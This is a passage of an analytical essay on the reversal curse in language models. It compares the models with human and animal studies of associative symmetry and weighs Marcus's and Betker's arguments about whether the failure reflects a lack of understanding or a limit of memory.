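Direction matters for ordered lists. Most people can easily say the alphabet forward but find it hard to say backward. In free recall experiments, people study a list of words and then say as many as they can in any order. After saying one word, they are about twice as likely to go on to the word that followed it in the list as to the word that came before it. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reports that this holds for short and long lists, for younger and older people, and even when people do a demanding task between one word and the next. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found that recall was better forward than backward even in lists of three words.

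These results resemble GPT-4's trouble going backward through *Pride and Prejudice*. People have a way around the problem, though. A commenter in the online discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper suggested that someone reciting a poem backward recalls a chunk of it forward, holds it in mind and rearranges it. If so, the reversal happens in working memory, which is roughly equivalent to a model's context. The commenter added that counting down is easy because people practice it.

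Berglund and colleagues mention the alphabet and cite several studies in which people found backward recall harder. They are unsure how this relates to the reversal curse, because people can recall things backward with more difficulty, while the models could not do it at all. A list is also a poor analogy for a fact like the one about Hawthorne, which joins only two things.

### Pairs of words

A closer parallel is an experiment in which people study pairs such as "journey–worship", then see one word and try to recall the other. In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought of learning as linking a stimulus to a response and expected the link to be stronger forward than backward.

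In 1962 the psychologists Asch and Ebenholtz proposed a principle of associative symmetry. They argued that learning a pair of words creates a single unit, so either word should bring back the other equally well. Earlier experiments had found that people recalled the second word from the first more easily than the reverse, but Asch and Ebenholtz blamed the way those experiments taught the pairs. People repeatedly saw the first word and had to say the second before it appeared. This gave them practice at producing the second words but not the first, which put them at a disadvantage when they were tested backward.

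Murdock's experiments in the 1960s avoided this problem by just showing people short lists of pairs and then testing them. Forward and backward recall were nearly identical, whether people had seen a pair once or three times and whether the test came early or late. But *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* describes a 1965 experiment in which backward recall was significantly poorer, even though every word came first in one pair and second in another, so that people practiced all the words equally. A year later, Horowitz and colleagues used similar lists and found no difference between forward and backward recall for pairs in which both words appeared in both positions. According to Kahana, when studies did find an asymmetry, it was typically smaller than 10%.

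People could recall pairs equally well in both directions on average even if they formed separate forward and backward links. They would then remember some pairs only forward and others only backward, so Kahana tested each pair twice. Fifteen students studied six lists of twelve noun pairs, shown for two seconds at a time, and read each pair aloud from left to right. After a distracting task, they tried to recall half of the pairs forward and half backward. After another distracting task, they took a second test, in the same direction as the first for some pairs and in the opposite direction for others.

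| Times the pair appeared | Forward recall, first test | Backward recall, first test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 71.8% |

To measure how well the first test predicted the second, Kahana used a statistic called Yule's Q,

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc),

where a is the number of pairs recalled on both tests, d the number recalled on neither, and b and c the numbers recalled on only the first or only the second. Suppose a student recalls 50 of 100 pairs both times, 40 neither time, and 5 on each test alone. Q is then about 0.98. If the two tests had nothing to do with each other, about 50 pairs would change between them, and Q would be 0.

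With everyone's results combined, Q was 0.99 when both tests ran in the same direction and 0.97 when they ran in opposite directions. Whether a student could recall "worship" when given "journey" therefore predicted whether they could do the reverse almost as well as it predicted their result on a repeat of the same test. Kahana concluded that the two directions are either one association or two very closely matched ones.

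Aenugu and Huber warn that averages can falsely suggest symmetry, because people with good memories tend to do well on both tests. Kahana's comparison between same-direction and opposite-direction tests partly addresses this, since a good memory should help with either. But both correlations were so close to 1 that a modest difference between them would be hard to see.

People's forward and reverse scores in this experiment differed by less than two percentage points, while fine-tuned GPT-3 could answer forward questions but almost no reverse ones.

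However, the conditions favored people. The students in Kahana's study knew they might be tested in either direction, and they saw both words at once, so they could rehearse the pair both ways. Next-token training doesn't give a model that opportunity.

An experiment by Wollen, Fox and Lowry in 1970 suggests that this matters. They showed pairs at one per second and had people read them aloud, which left little chance for silent rehearsal. One group always took forward tests and the other backward tests. Partway through learning, the forward group remembered more.

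### Pairs that mean something

Random noun pairs have another weakness as a comparison, since nothing connects "journey" with "worship" except the list. A fact connects two things by a particular relation, and that relation is usually different in each direction.

*Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically* (Popov, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared unrelated pairs, like "baker–mountain", with related ones, like "hunter–forest". People studied thirty of each, then took up to eight rounds of tests that alternated between forward and backward. They saw the correct answer after every attempt.

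Popov and colleagues tested people on word pairs over several rounds, alternating the direction of the test. If people store a pair as one two-way association, practice in either direction should strengthen it, and scores should rise every round. If they store two separate links, a forward test should help only later forward tests, so scores should rise in steps, with no improvement from the first round to the second but some by the third. Scores rose steadily for unrelated pairs and in steps for related pairs. Popov and colleagues concluded that people store a single association for unrelated words but separate ones for words with a meaningful connection.

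This is close to what Coda-Forno and colleagues found in models that can answer in both directions, which also seem to store two entries. If facts behave like related pairs, people don't store a fact once in a form that works both ways, so that can't be what separates them from the fine-tuned models. People did about as well on their first backward test as they had on the forward test before it, so they must already have had some basis for answering in that direction. Some of their success may have been guesswork, because the test gave the first letter of the answer, and someone who sees "forest" and an H might think of a hunter without remembering the pair.

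These experiments used single words rather than sentences about people. To make a direct comparison with the main experiment in *The Reversal Curse*, researchers would have participants read thirty versions of each invented fact, always with the name first, without telling them that they would later have to produce the name. A second group would read the description first, to check that participants could produce such unfamiliar names at all. The models could do this when trained with the description first, but people might not be able to.

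### Other animals

Animal studies are relevant because an animal can learn an association without any sentence to draw inferences from. In the usual test, an animal sees a shape A1 and earns food by choosing B1 rather than B2. When it sees A2, it earns food by choosing B2. The experimenter then shows B1 and offers a choice between A1 and A2. Choosing A1 is evidence of symmetry, which the psychologist Murray Sidman treated as one of three signs that a learner regards two things as equivalent. The other two are matching a thing to itself, and matching A to C after learning to match A to B and B to C.

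In 1982 Sidman and colleagues reported that most of the preschool children they tested passed the symmetry test after very little training. Their monkeys and baboons failed it, even after extra training to make sure they recognized each shape wherever it appeared.

Later studies have found only slightly more evidence of symmetry. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) cites reviews covering 40 animal studies. Sixteen of the studies found no evidence of symmetry and seven found clear evidence. Of those seven, five involved pigeons, two involved sea lions, and none involved primates.

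Chartier and Fagot then tested twenty baboons, which needed about 2,000 to 2,600 trials on average to learn each set of two pairs. In the first block of trials after the experimenters reversed the pairs, the baboons chose correctly 54.1% of the time when the partners stayed the same and 45.6% when the partners were swapped. Chance was 50%, so the baboons seem to have had a slight tendency to reverse, but a much weaker one than people have.

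All seven of the clearly positive studies had given the animals some additional training. One taught sea lions some of the pairs in both directions and tested them on others. Berglund and colleagues similarly included some facts in both orders when training their models, but the models still failed to reverse the others. Kim and colleagues' models did learn to infer missing directions from related facts, so for both animals and models, the ability to reverse a new association may depend on the right experience with earlier ones.

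Subjects who fail to choose the right shape may still have some knowledge of the reverse. To look for such knowledge, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2023) measured brain activity in people and macaques (*Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*). In their first experiment, 31 people and two monkeys learned to associate pictures with spoken nonsense words. During training, some pairs always began with the picture and others with the word. During the scan, most trials repeated the learned pairs, but some presented the wrong partner, the reverse order, or both. A stronger response to a wrong partner would show that the brain had expected the right one.

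After 24 exposures to each pair, people responded more strongly to wrong partners than to correct ones in both the learned and the reversed order, and no brain region showed a significant difference between the two orders. Monkeys needed about 960 exposures to each pair before they showed consistent surprise, and they showed it only in the learned order.

The researchers suspected that spoken words might be hard for monkeys, so they ran a second experiment with pictures, abstract shapes and larger rewards for some pairs. Three monkeys learned these associations from 24 exposures but again showed no surprise at mismatched pairs in reverse order, while people again did. People also rated the correct reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the pairs they had studied, despite seeing them far less often, which the researchers describe as a memory illusion.

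The monkeys showed no sign of even partial knowledge of the reverse. Neither did the models when Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities they assigned to names. But the two experiments involved only four monkeys in total, and the journal's editors called the macaque evidence "necessarily incomplete", partly because the learning and life experience of humans and macaques are so hard to compare.

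### Reversing too much

Chartier and Fagot also reviewed 37 human studies and found that nearly all had flaws that might have encouraged reversal. Some had instructions that described the pairs as going both ways, and most kept both members of a pair on screen together.

To answer these criticisms, Navarro and Wasserman (2025, *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*) used a task in which reversing a learned rule gave the wrong answer. People learned by trial and error which color pattern went with each object and which object went with each pattern, but the two sets of rules did not match. For example, the right choice for object 5 was pattern 5, but the right choice for pattern 5 was object 8. On some trials with pattern 5, the wrong option was object 5. Someone who learned each rule in only one direction would find these conflict trials no harder than the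 rest.

In a group that never saw a two-way pair, accuracy was 54% on conflict trials and 71% on the others, and 19 of the 20 people did worse on conflict trials. In another group, which had a one-second gap between the first picture and the two options, accuracy was 58% on conflict trials and 75% on the others. People kept reversing the rules despite repeated feedback that they were wrong. Pigeons had shown no such difference in an earlier version of the task.

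This is strong evidence that people spontaneously reverse what they learn, but the reversal is not logically valid. "If object 5 appears, choose pattern 5" does not entail "if pattern 5 appears, choose object 5". Even in Sidman's test, choosing A1 after B1 is a reasonable guess rather than a valid inference. The title of a 2021 study of infants and chimpanzees by Imai and colleagues identifies the symmetry bias with the fallacy of affirming the consequent and calls it a prerequisite for learning words. A child who has learned to expect the word "dog" on seeing a dog also needs to go from the word to the animal, and learning every word twice would take a long time.

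People make the same mistake about classes. When they hear that all A are B, they often conclude that all B are A, which logicians call illicit conversion. Suppose all ten surgeons in a hospital wear green. If only two other people there wear green, a stranger in green has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being a surgeon. If forty others do, the chance is 10/50, or 20%. The reversal is sometimes a good bet, which may be why people make it so readily, but they can't tell whether it is from "all surgeons wear green" alone.

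A person who answers "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" after reading the sentence about Hawthorne might be using logic, or might have a habit of linking things both ways. As with models, we can test this by checking whether the person also reverses statements whose converse doesn't follow, and people often do. The strongest recent models almost never make this mistake with premises in their prompt, even though models have so much trouble reversing what they learned in training. So a readiness to reverse statements and an ability to tell when reversal is valid can each occur without the other.

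### Names, faces and rehearsal

Everyday examples can overstate how much people resemble the models. In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, Betker describes picturing someone's face when hearing their name, but often failing to recall the name when seeing the face. Betker thinks this difficulty is common and explains why people like to play "who is that actor?" while watching a film.

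This example changes more than the direction. A name is an arbitrary string of sounds that has to be exactly right, while nobody checks the face a person pictures. The question about Tom Cruise's mother has the same problem. An English speaker could easily recognize "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after seeing it once but find it much harder to produce, whereas "Tom Cruise" comes readily to mind. As with Asch and Ebenholtz's point about practice, people may do better in one direction simply because its answer is easier to produce. This would make the question about the mother harder for people, but GPT-4 did worse on the question about her son, so something else must explain its failure.

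People may be worse at reversal than other everyday examples suggest. The commenter who discussed poems suspected that people learn in only one direction, but usually repeat a fact to themselves in both orders while memorizing it. Someone learning Spanish, for example, might say "casa, house, casa, house". The commenter guessed that most facts people remember from newspapers also reach them in both orders, and called the whole idea highly speculative.

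If this is right, people reverse a fact while they are reading it and then store the result. Even small models can reverse a sentence in their prompt, but ordinary training doesn't include a step in which the model draws inferences from what it has just read. Lampinen and colleagues in effect added such a step when they trained a model on written-out inferences from its training text.

A rehearsal explanation fits the forward advantage that Wollen and colleagues found when people had little time to repeat the pairs. It less clearly explains the brain responses of people who had only watched pictures and listened to nonsense words, though they could have rehearsed between trials.

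Another commenter used this uncertainty to defend training on reversed text. Critics call such training a workaround because human brains supposedly don't need it, but the commenter pointed out that nobody knows how people learn and that brains might be doing something similar. That possibility makes the human comparison less useful to both sides. People may be giving themselves practice in both directions, so their success can't show that a learner should manage without it.

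### Do human limits excuse a model?

Betker takes people's memory lapses as a sign that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, since someone who can't name an actor they know well has not reasoned badly. Betker compares asking a model for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son to asking a stranger the same question with no context, and suspects that even strong *Jeopardy!* contestants would have similar trouble with obscure relationships.

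In a footnote, Marcus rejects this kind of comparison with people. He argues that people are slower and less accurate at multiplying 999.252 by 13.1 than 100 by 13, but nobody would accept the same from a calculator. He thinks computers should make "optimal use of information given", whatever people's limits are.

Marcus is right that a common human weakness doesn't make a machine's weakness acceptable. Human lapses also excuse the models less than Betker's examples suggest, because in the experiments people recall simple pairs about equally well in both directions. But Betker mainly uses the lapses to identify what went wrong, and the calculator comparison doesn't address that. A calculator that lost a number from its memory would be faulty, but not in its multiplication. In the comparison, the calculator also receives both numbers, while the model is asked about *Abyssal Melodies* without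 being shown the sentence about Hawthorne.

Marcus sometimes uses living creatures as a standard too. Drawing on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks, Marcus writes that we expect even nonverbal creatures that understand a in relation to b to understand b in relation to a. The results with monkeys and baboons cast doubt on this expectation if it means that an animal that has learned to go from a to b can also go from b to a. They are less of a problem if it means only that the animal can represent both relations, since a monkey might be able to learn either order without inferring one from the other.

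## Does the failure count against understanding, or only against memory?

Marcus and Betker both accept that GPT-4 can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from memory, and that a chatbot can easily answer the question when the prompt identifies Tom Cruise's mother. Marcus thinks this reveals a lack of understanding, while Betker thinks it shows the reasoning is fine.

### The two arguments

Marcus's argument has roughly four steps:

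1. A system that understands a relation between two things can use it starting from either one.
2. Language models can't do this with facts they learned in training.
3. So they don't understand the relations in those facts.
4. The cause is that they lack explicit variables and operations over variables.

The last step comes from Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind*. A rule such as "for any x and y, if x is y, then y is x" contains variables, so it works for any names, including new ones. Marcus argued that a network without such rules has to rely on examples and will fail on cases outside them. In 1998 he found that the neural networks of the day had trouble generalizing identity, and he sees the reversal curse as the same problem. He calls today's models "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend on the exact question and on what was in the training data.

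Betker's argument, in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, goes like this:

1. Loading a fact from the weights is a lookup, which uses no logic.
2. Reasoning happens entirely within the context.
3. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the context.
4. So the reversal curse is a failure of lookup and not of reasoning.

Betker compares a model's internal state to the small bank of registers in a computer processor. A prompt that mentions Colorado and December fills this state with facts about mountains and winter, which make "snowy" a likely next word. Because space is limited, training favors loading only facts that usually help with prediction, and the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" loads very few. Models learn to reason about relations, by contrast, because it helps them predict text such as computer code. In Betker's example, GPT-3.5 could easily work out the result of a short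 program that stores the name "john" in a variable, puts the variable in a list and compares each item in the list with "john".

This example is a problem for Marcus's fourth step, because following such a program requires keeping track of a variable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a simple mechanism of this general kind, called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, and it works as well for random tokens as for famous names. Networks can therefore learn procedures that apply to any content without being given explicit variables.

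Betker's first step has problems too. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports on models trained from scratch on sentences about small groups of invented people. Some groups had both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so the models could learn how the two relations fit together. Others had only the first sentence. For these, the researchers asked the models "Who is the son of A?", which uses the inverse relation but still goes from A to B, as the training sentence did. In the best conditions, the models got more than 95% of such questions right. They did far worse on questions that go from B to A, such as "Who is the father of B?", even though these repeat the relation in the training sentence and need no inference about fathers and sons.

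If the models inferred that B is the son of A, they did so without the premise in the prompt, which shouldn't be possible on Betker's account. But they may have used a shortcut, since a model could also do well by ignoring the word "son" and giving whichever person's name usually followed A's. With 2,000 groups in the training data, models did very well on inverse questions about people they had memorized but scored near 0% when the prompt introduced new people, so they hadn't learned a general rule. With more data, models could answer these questions about new people correctly more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on memorized people fell, to below 5% with 200,000 groups. The researchers attribute the fall to the number of names the models had to remember.

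A model can apply a relation to people described in its prompt while failing to recall people from its training data, which fits Betker's distinction between reasoning and recall. Kim and colleagues' models are better evidence that inference can also use facts stored in the weights, since they answered questions about family relations that no training sentence had stated.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed

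Marcus says that Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) directly anticipated the reversal curse. Its best-known argument concerns the systematicity of thought, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, are made of the same parts. Any native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book might be able to say only the first.

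They expected the same of animals. An animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

The reversal curse is a different kind of failure. Systematicity requires only that someone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John." These are different claims, and neither follows from the other. Systematicity doesn't require inferring one from the other, or recalling John when asked about the girl. A person who has forgotten who composed *Abyssal Melodies* can still understand the suggestion that it was Hawthorne. GPT-3 could evidently form the sentence in either order, because it did so when the fact was in its prompt.

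Fodor and Pylyshyn set aside the kind of learning tested with invented people. They said that systematicity is a property of a language's grammar, not its vocabulary, since someone can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". They added that people who concentrate on "the psychology of learning and searching lists" are likely to miss systematicity. Learning that Hawthorne composed a certain piece seems more like learning a word than learning grammar.

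A later part of their paper, on the systematicity of inference, supports Marcus better. They argued that a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer it from "P and Q", because the two inferences have the same form. They complained that nothing in the design of neural networks ruled out a mind that could draw such inferences only from premises it had acquired on a Tuesday. Language models are a little like this, because they can reverse a premise they are reading but usually not one they acquired in training.

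Even so, Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle was that having one thought tends to cause another, all else being equal. Someone who misses a conclusion because they can't recall a premise they once learned isn't reasoning strangely. When a model is asked "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the question doesn't trigger recall of the sentence about Hawthorne, so the principle doesn't predict that the model will draw the conclusion.

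Marcus's first step also needs a restriction on which terms one can swap. In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson (2004) starts from the philosopher Robert Cummins's definition, under which a systematic system that can process a sentence can also process variants that rearrange its parts or replace them with others of the same grammatical category. Johnson argues that English fails this test, because "John put his gear down" is grammatical and "John stowed his gear down" is not, although "put" and "stowed" are both verbs. Whether a language passes depends on how finely one sorts its words into kinds. "Is" raises the same difficulty, since a name and a phrase like "a recluse" can stand on either side of it without being interchangeable.

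Marcus's appeal holds up only as a point about guarantees. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network with matching capacities for "a loves b" and "b loves a". They objected that nothing in the theory of such networks ensured this, so it would be a lucky accident if every mind turned out that way. Kim and colleagues' experiments with invented families fit the objection surprisingly well, because a model's random initialization could determine whether it learned to supply the missing directions. Marcus is right that the design of these models doesn't guarantee that they can use a fact in either direction, but the successful models show that the design allows it.

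### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealized knowledge of a grammar, and performance as what the speaker does with it in practice. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most people can't understand it when they first hear it. With time and a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died, so their trouble comes from limited memory rather than ignorance of grammar.

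In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Performance can overstate or understate competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They object that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount language models' successes and seldom to excuse their failures.

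Marcus compares the reversal curse to a counterexample in mathematics, such as 9, which refutes the claim that all odd numbers are prime even though 3, 5 and 7 fit it. This works against the claim that models always reverse what they learn, but the claim that they can reverse statements is harder to refute, because a system can have an ability and sometimes fail to use it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a failure shows that a system lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is consistent with its having that capacity. The paper's example is models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so they may fail because they can't see the letters, as a person with blurred vision might.

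The reversal failures are much more regular than an anxious student's mistakes, but an obstacle can also cause regular failures. A model that receives words as tokens, for example, will consistently have trouble with letters. A better test is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the ability appears. Typing "strawberry" with spaces between the letters removes the obstacle without revealing the count. Putting the sentence about Hawthorne in the prompt does the same for reversal, and the models then succeed, so it is reasonable to disregard the original failure when judging whether they can make this inference.

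When the prompt contains the fact, a correct answer doesn't show that the fine-tuned models know who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A student who answers correctly with the textbook open can read and reason, but may not know the subject. Without the fact in the prompt, the models fail because of how they normally store what they have learned, so the failure can't be set aside like a student's exam nerves. On Firestone's definition, competence includes the internal states that would explain a correct answer. The fine-tuned models probably lack one of those states, a link from the music to Hawthorne, so the distinction between competence and performance counts against their knowledge even though it clears their reasoning.

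Letting a model think before it answers makes some of its failures easier to excuse, because the model has to recall the fact itself. If GPT-4 can find Tom Cruise by listing celebrities and their mothers, its failure to name him immediately looks like a failure of performance. This excuse is weaker for an obscure chemist whom no such search would find.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) doubts that current models have a competence distinct from their performance in the way people do. People do better with nested sentences, like the one about the rat, when they have more time and memory, and the paper sees no reason to think that language models would. But extra room to think does change how models answer reverse questions, as it did for GPT-5, so the distinction between competence and performance has some use here, whether or not it applies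 to grammar.

### Two standards for knowing a fact

Calderon and colleagues' two standards, for a fact being encoded and for its being known, can give opposite verdicts on the same model. The first standard asks for a right answer in some context, and the second for right answers in all equivalent contexts, including questions in both directions. A model that can say what Hawthorne composed, but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, meets the first and fails the second. Betker seems to have the first in mind when describing a "light bulb moment", in which a person "already knew everything" but needed the right context to bring it out. Marcus grants the models knowledge in this weak sense too, and complains about what they can't do with it. (He writes that a model knows Tom is Mary Lee's son but can't work out that she is his mother, which is the wrong way round for GPT-4.)

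Neither standard matches the ordinary meaning of "know" very well. Someone who can finish a textbook sentence only when given the rest of the paragraph meets the first standard but barely knows what the sentence says. Under the second, a person with an actor's name on the tip of their tongue would not know the name. The second standard also becomes stricter with every question added. If a model passed each of four questions for 90% of facts, and the results were independent, it would count as knowing only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the facts.

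The second standard also can't support Marcus's first step without circular reasoning. The forward and reverse questions have different answers, so they are equivalent only in the sense that the same fact answers both. Anyone who requires both answers already assumes that knowing a fact means being able to use it in either direction.

It is still informative to see how often the two directions come apart. Calderon and colleagues' percentages for GPT-5 without thinking make it possible to work this out for the facts it had encoded:

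| | Both reverse questions right | At least one reverse question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both forward questions right | 65% | 18% |
| At least one forward question wrong | 9% | 8% |

If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, the top left figure would be about 61%. It is only a little higher, and GPT-5 passed in exactly one direction for more than a quarter of the facts. That would be odd if it held each fact in a single form that served both directions. Some of the mismatch must come from the questions, because they have different answers and the reverse ones tend to contain extra clues. GPT-5 might also sometimes pass one forward question and fail another about the same fact. Wording probably isn't the main reason, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stuck closely to the Wikipedia text and more natural ones.

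### Sentences, relations and subjects

Many philosophers think of understanding as grasping how things are connected. Beckmann and Queloz build on this tradition, citing Ludwig Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig, who thinks it involves grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Others, such as Alison Hills, emphasize abilities such as drawing conclusions about new cases. On either account, understanding takes more than having a collection of facts. But a person can understand a sentence, a relation or a whole subject, and the reversal curse has very different implications for each.

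The failure gives little reason to doubt that models understand the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", at least in the sense of being able to use it. They can answer questions about it in new wording and reverse it when it appears in the prompt.

To understand the relation "mother of", a model would need to know that if A is B's mother, then B is A's child, and be able to apply this to people it has never encountered. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) takes the reversal curse as evidence that models lack this understanding. It argues that they instead learn a separate pathway for each syntactic form, and that balancing the two orders in the training data wouldn't help. The experiment with fathers and sons counts against the first claim, because the models had no trouble switching from "father" to "son" as long as they could still go from A to B. The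 separation therefore seems to depend on direction, not syntactic form. The father-son study also counts against the second claim, since its models showed almost no gap once they had facts in both orders. They may have merely learned two pathways, but it would take a further test to show that they don't understand the relation, because they would no longer fail at reversal.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the success in context, that the reversal curse reflects how training stores facts and not an inability to understand that a relation is symmetric. This seems closer to the truth, although copying the right name from a prompt takes little understanding. The same work describes a failure that is harder to blame on memory. Models can correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then fail to apply it, which researchers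 call "Potemkin understanding". The model has just written the definition, so it doesn't lack the relevant fact.

Understanding a subject means having facts about it that fit together, and the reversal curse most undermines this kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding in language models. At the first, conceptual understanding, a model uses a single internal representation for different presentations of the same thing. For example, researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to pictures of it and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model described itself as the bridge.

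A description of the bridge therefore evokes the same concept in the model as its name does. In the models that learned about Hawthorne with his name first, "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" apparently doesn't evoke any particular concept, since it made his name no more probable than a random one. By Beckmann and Queloz's criterion, these models have not formed a unified concept of Hawthorne, even if they can describe him perfectly.

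Beckmann and Queloz's second level of understanding concerns facts about the world. They explain that a model can recall where the bridge is because its weights lead from its representation of the bridge to its representation of San Francisco. But these weights work in only one direction. If understanding means grasping a connection between two things, a model that can follow the connection only from the bridge to the city seems to have only partly grasped it.

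Their third level is grasping a general principle that unifies many facts. A model might grasp such a principle for family relations and still fail to apply it to a particular family whose facts are stored in its weights. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of general procedures, memorized answers and crude shortcuts. This makes it risky to infer from one failure that a model has no general procedure, or from one success that it will use the procedure everywhere.

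### Is memory part of understanding?

Betker's conclusion assumes that a failure of memory doesn't affect a model's understanding. Suppose a medical student can list the symptoms of any disease but can't think of the disease when a patient describes those symptoms. The student reasons perfectly with the textbook open at the right page. Few people would say that the student understands medicine and merely has a memory problem, because understanding medicine includes having one's knowledge organized so that the relevant parts come to mind.

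On this view, Marcus and Betker are arguing over a false choice. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) comes close to this view. It says that the way models encode knowledge stops them from generalizing to simple logical consequences of their training data, so a fault in storage shows up as missing conclusions. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* lists the reversal curse separately, but its category of compositional reasoning failures would fit this description. In these failures, a model is capable of each component but can't integrate them. Models can recall the sentence about Hawthorne when given his name, and can reverse the sentence when given it, but they don't combine these abilities when given only the music.

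In the online discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, a commenter drew an analogy to database design. A well-organized database stores a family's address once, and each family member's record points to it. Designers sometimes copy the address into every record for speed, which they call denormalizing the data, but then correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. The commenter suspected that language models hold many facts this way, with separate versions for different situations.

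Later editing experiments support this for the reversal curse, because changing a model's answer to a forward question often left its answer to the reverse question unchanged. After such an edit, a model might name a new composer for a piece and still list the piece among the old composer's works. That is a problem of memory organization, but a person who held both opinions without noticing the conflict would not understand the matter well.

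Some evidence also supports distinguishing memory from reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz report a study by Merullo and colleagues, who looked for weights that matter to only a few inputs. Removing these weights made models worse at reciting memorized text and answering questions from memory, but had much less effect on logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt. Betker's two processes therefore seem to depend on partly different weights. This helps to explain how one can fail without the other, but it doesn't show that understanding involves only one of them, since the medical student's memory and reasoning might also depend on different parts of the brain.

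The student example is persuasive because the problem affects a whole subject. Forgetting the name of one rare disease wouldn't make anyone a bad doctor, and a model that can't say who composed one obscure piece may still understand music well. The problem is more likely to affect a whole subject in a new field with only a few papers, which is the kind of case Evans raised.
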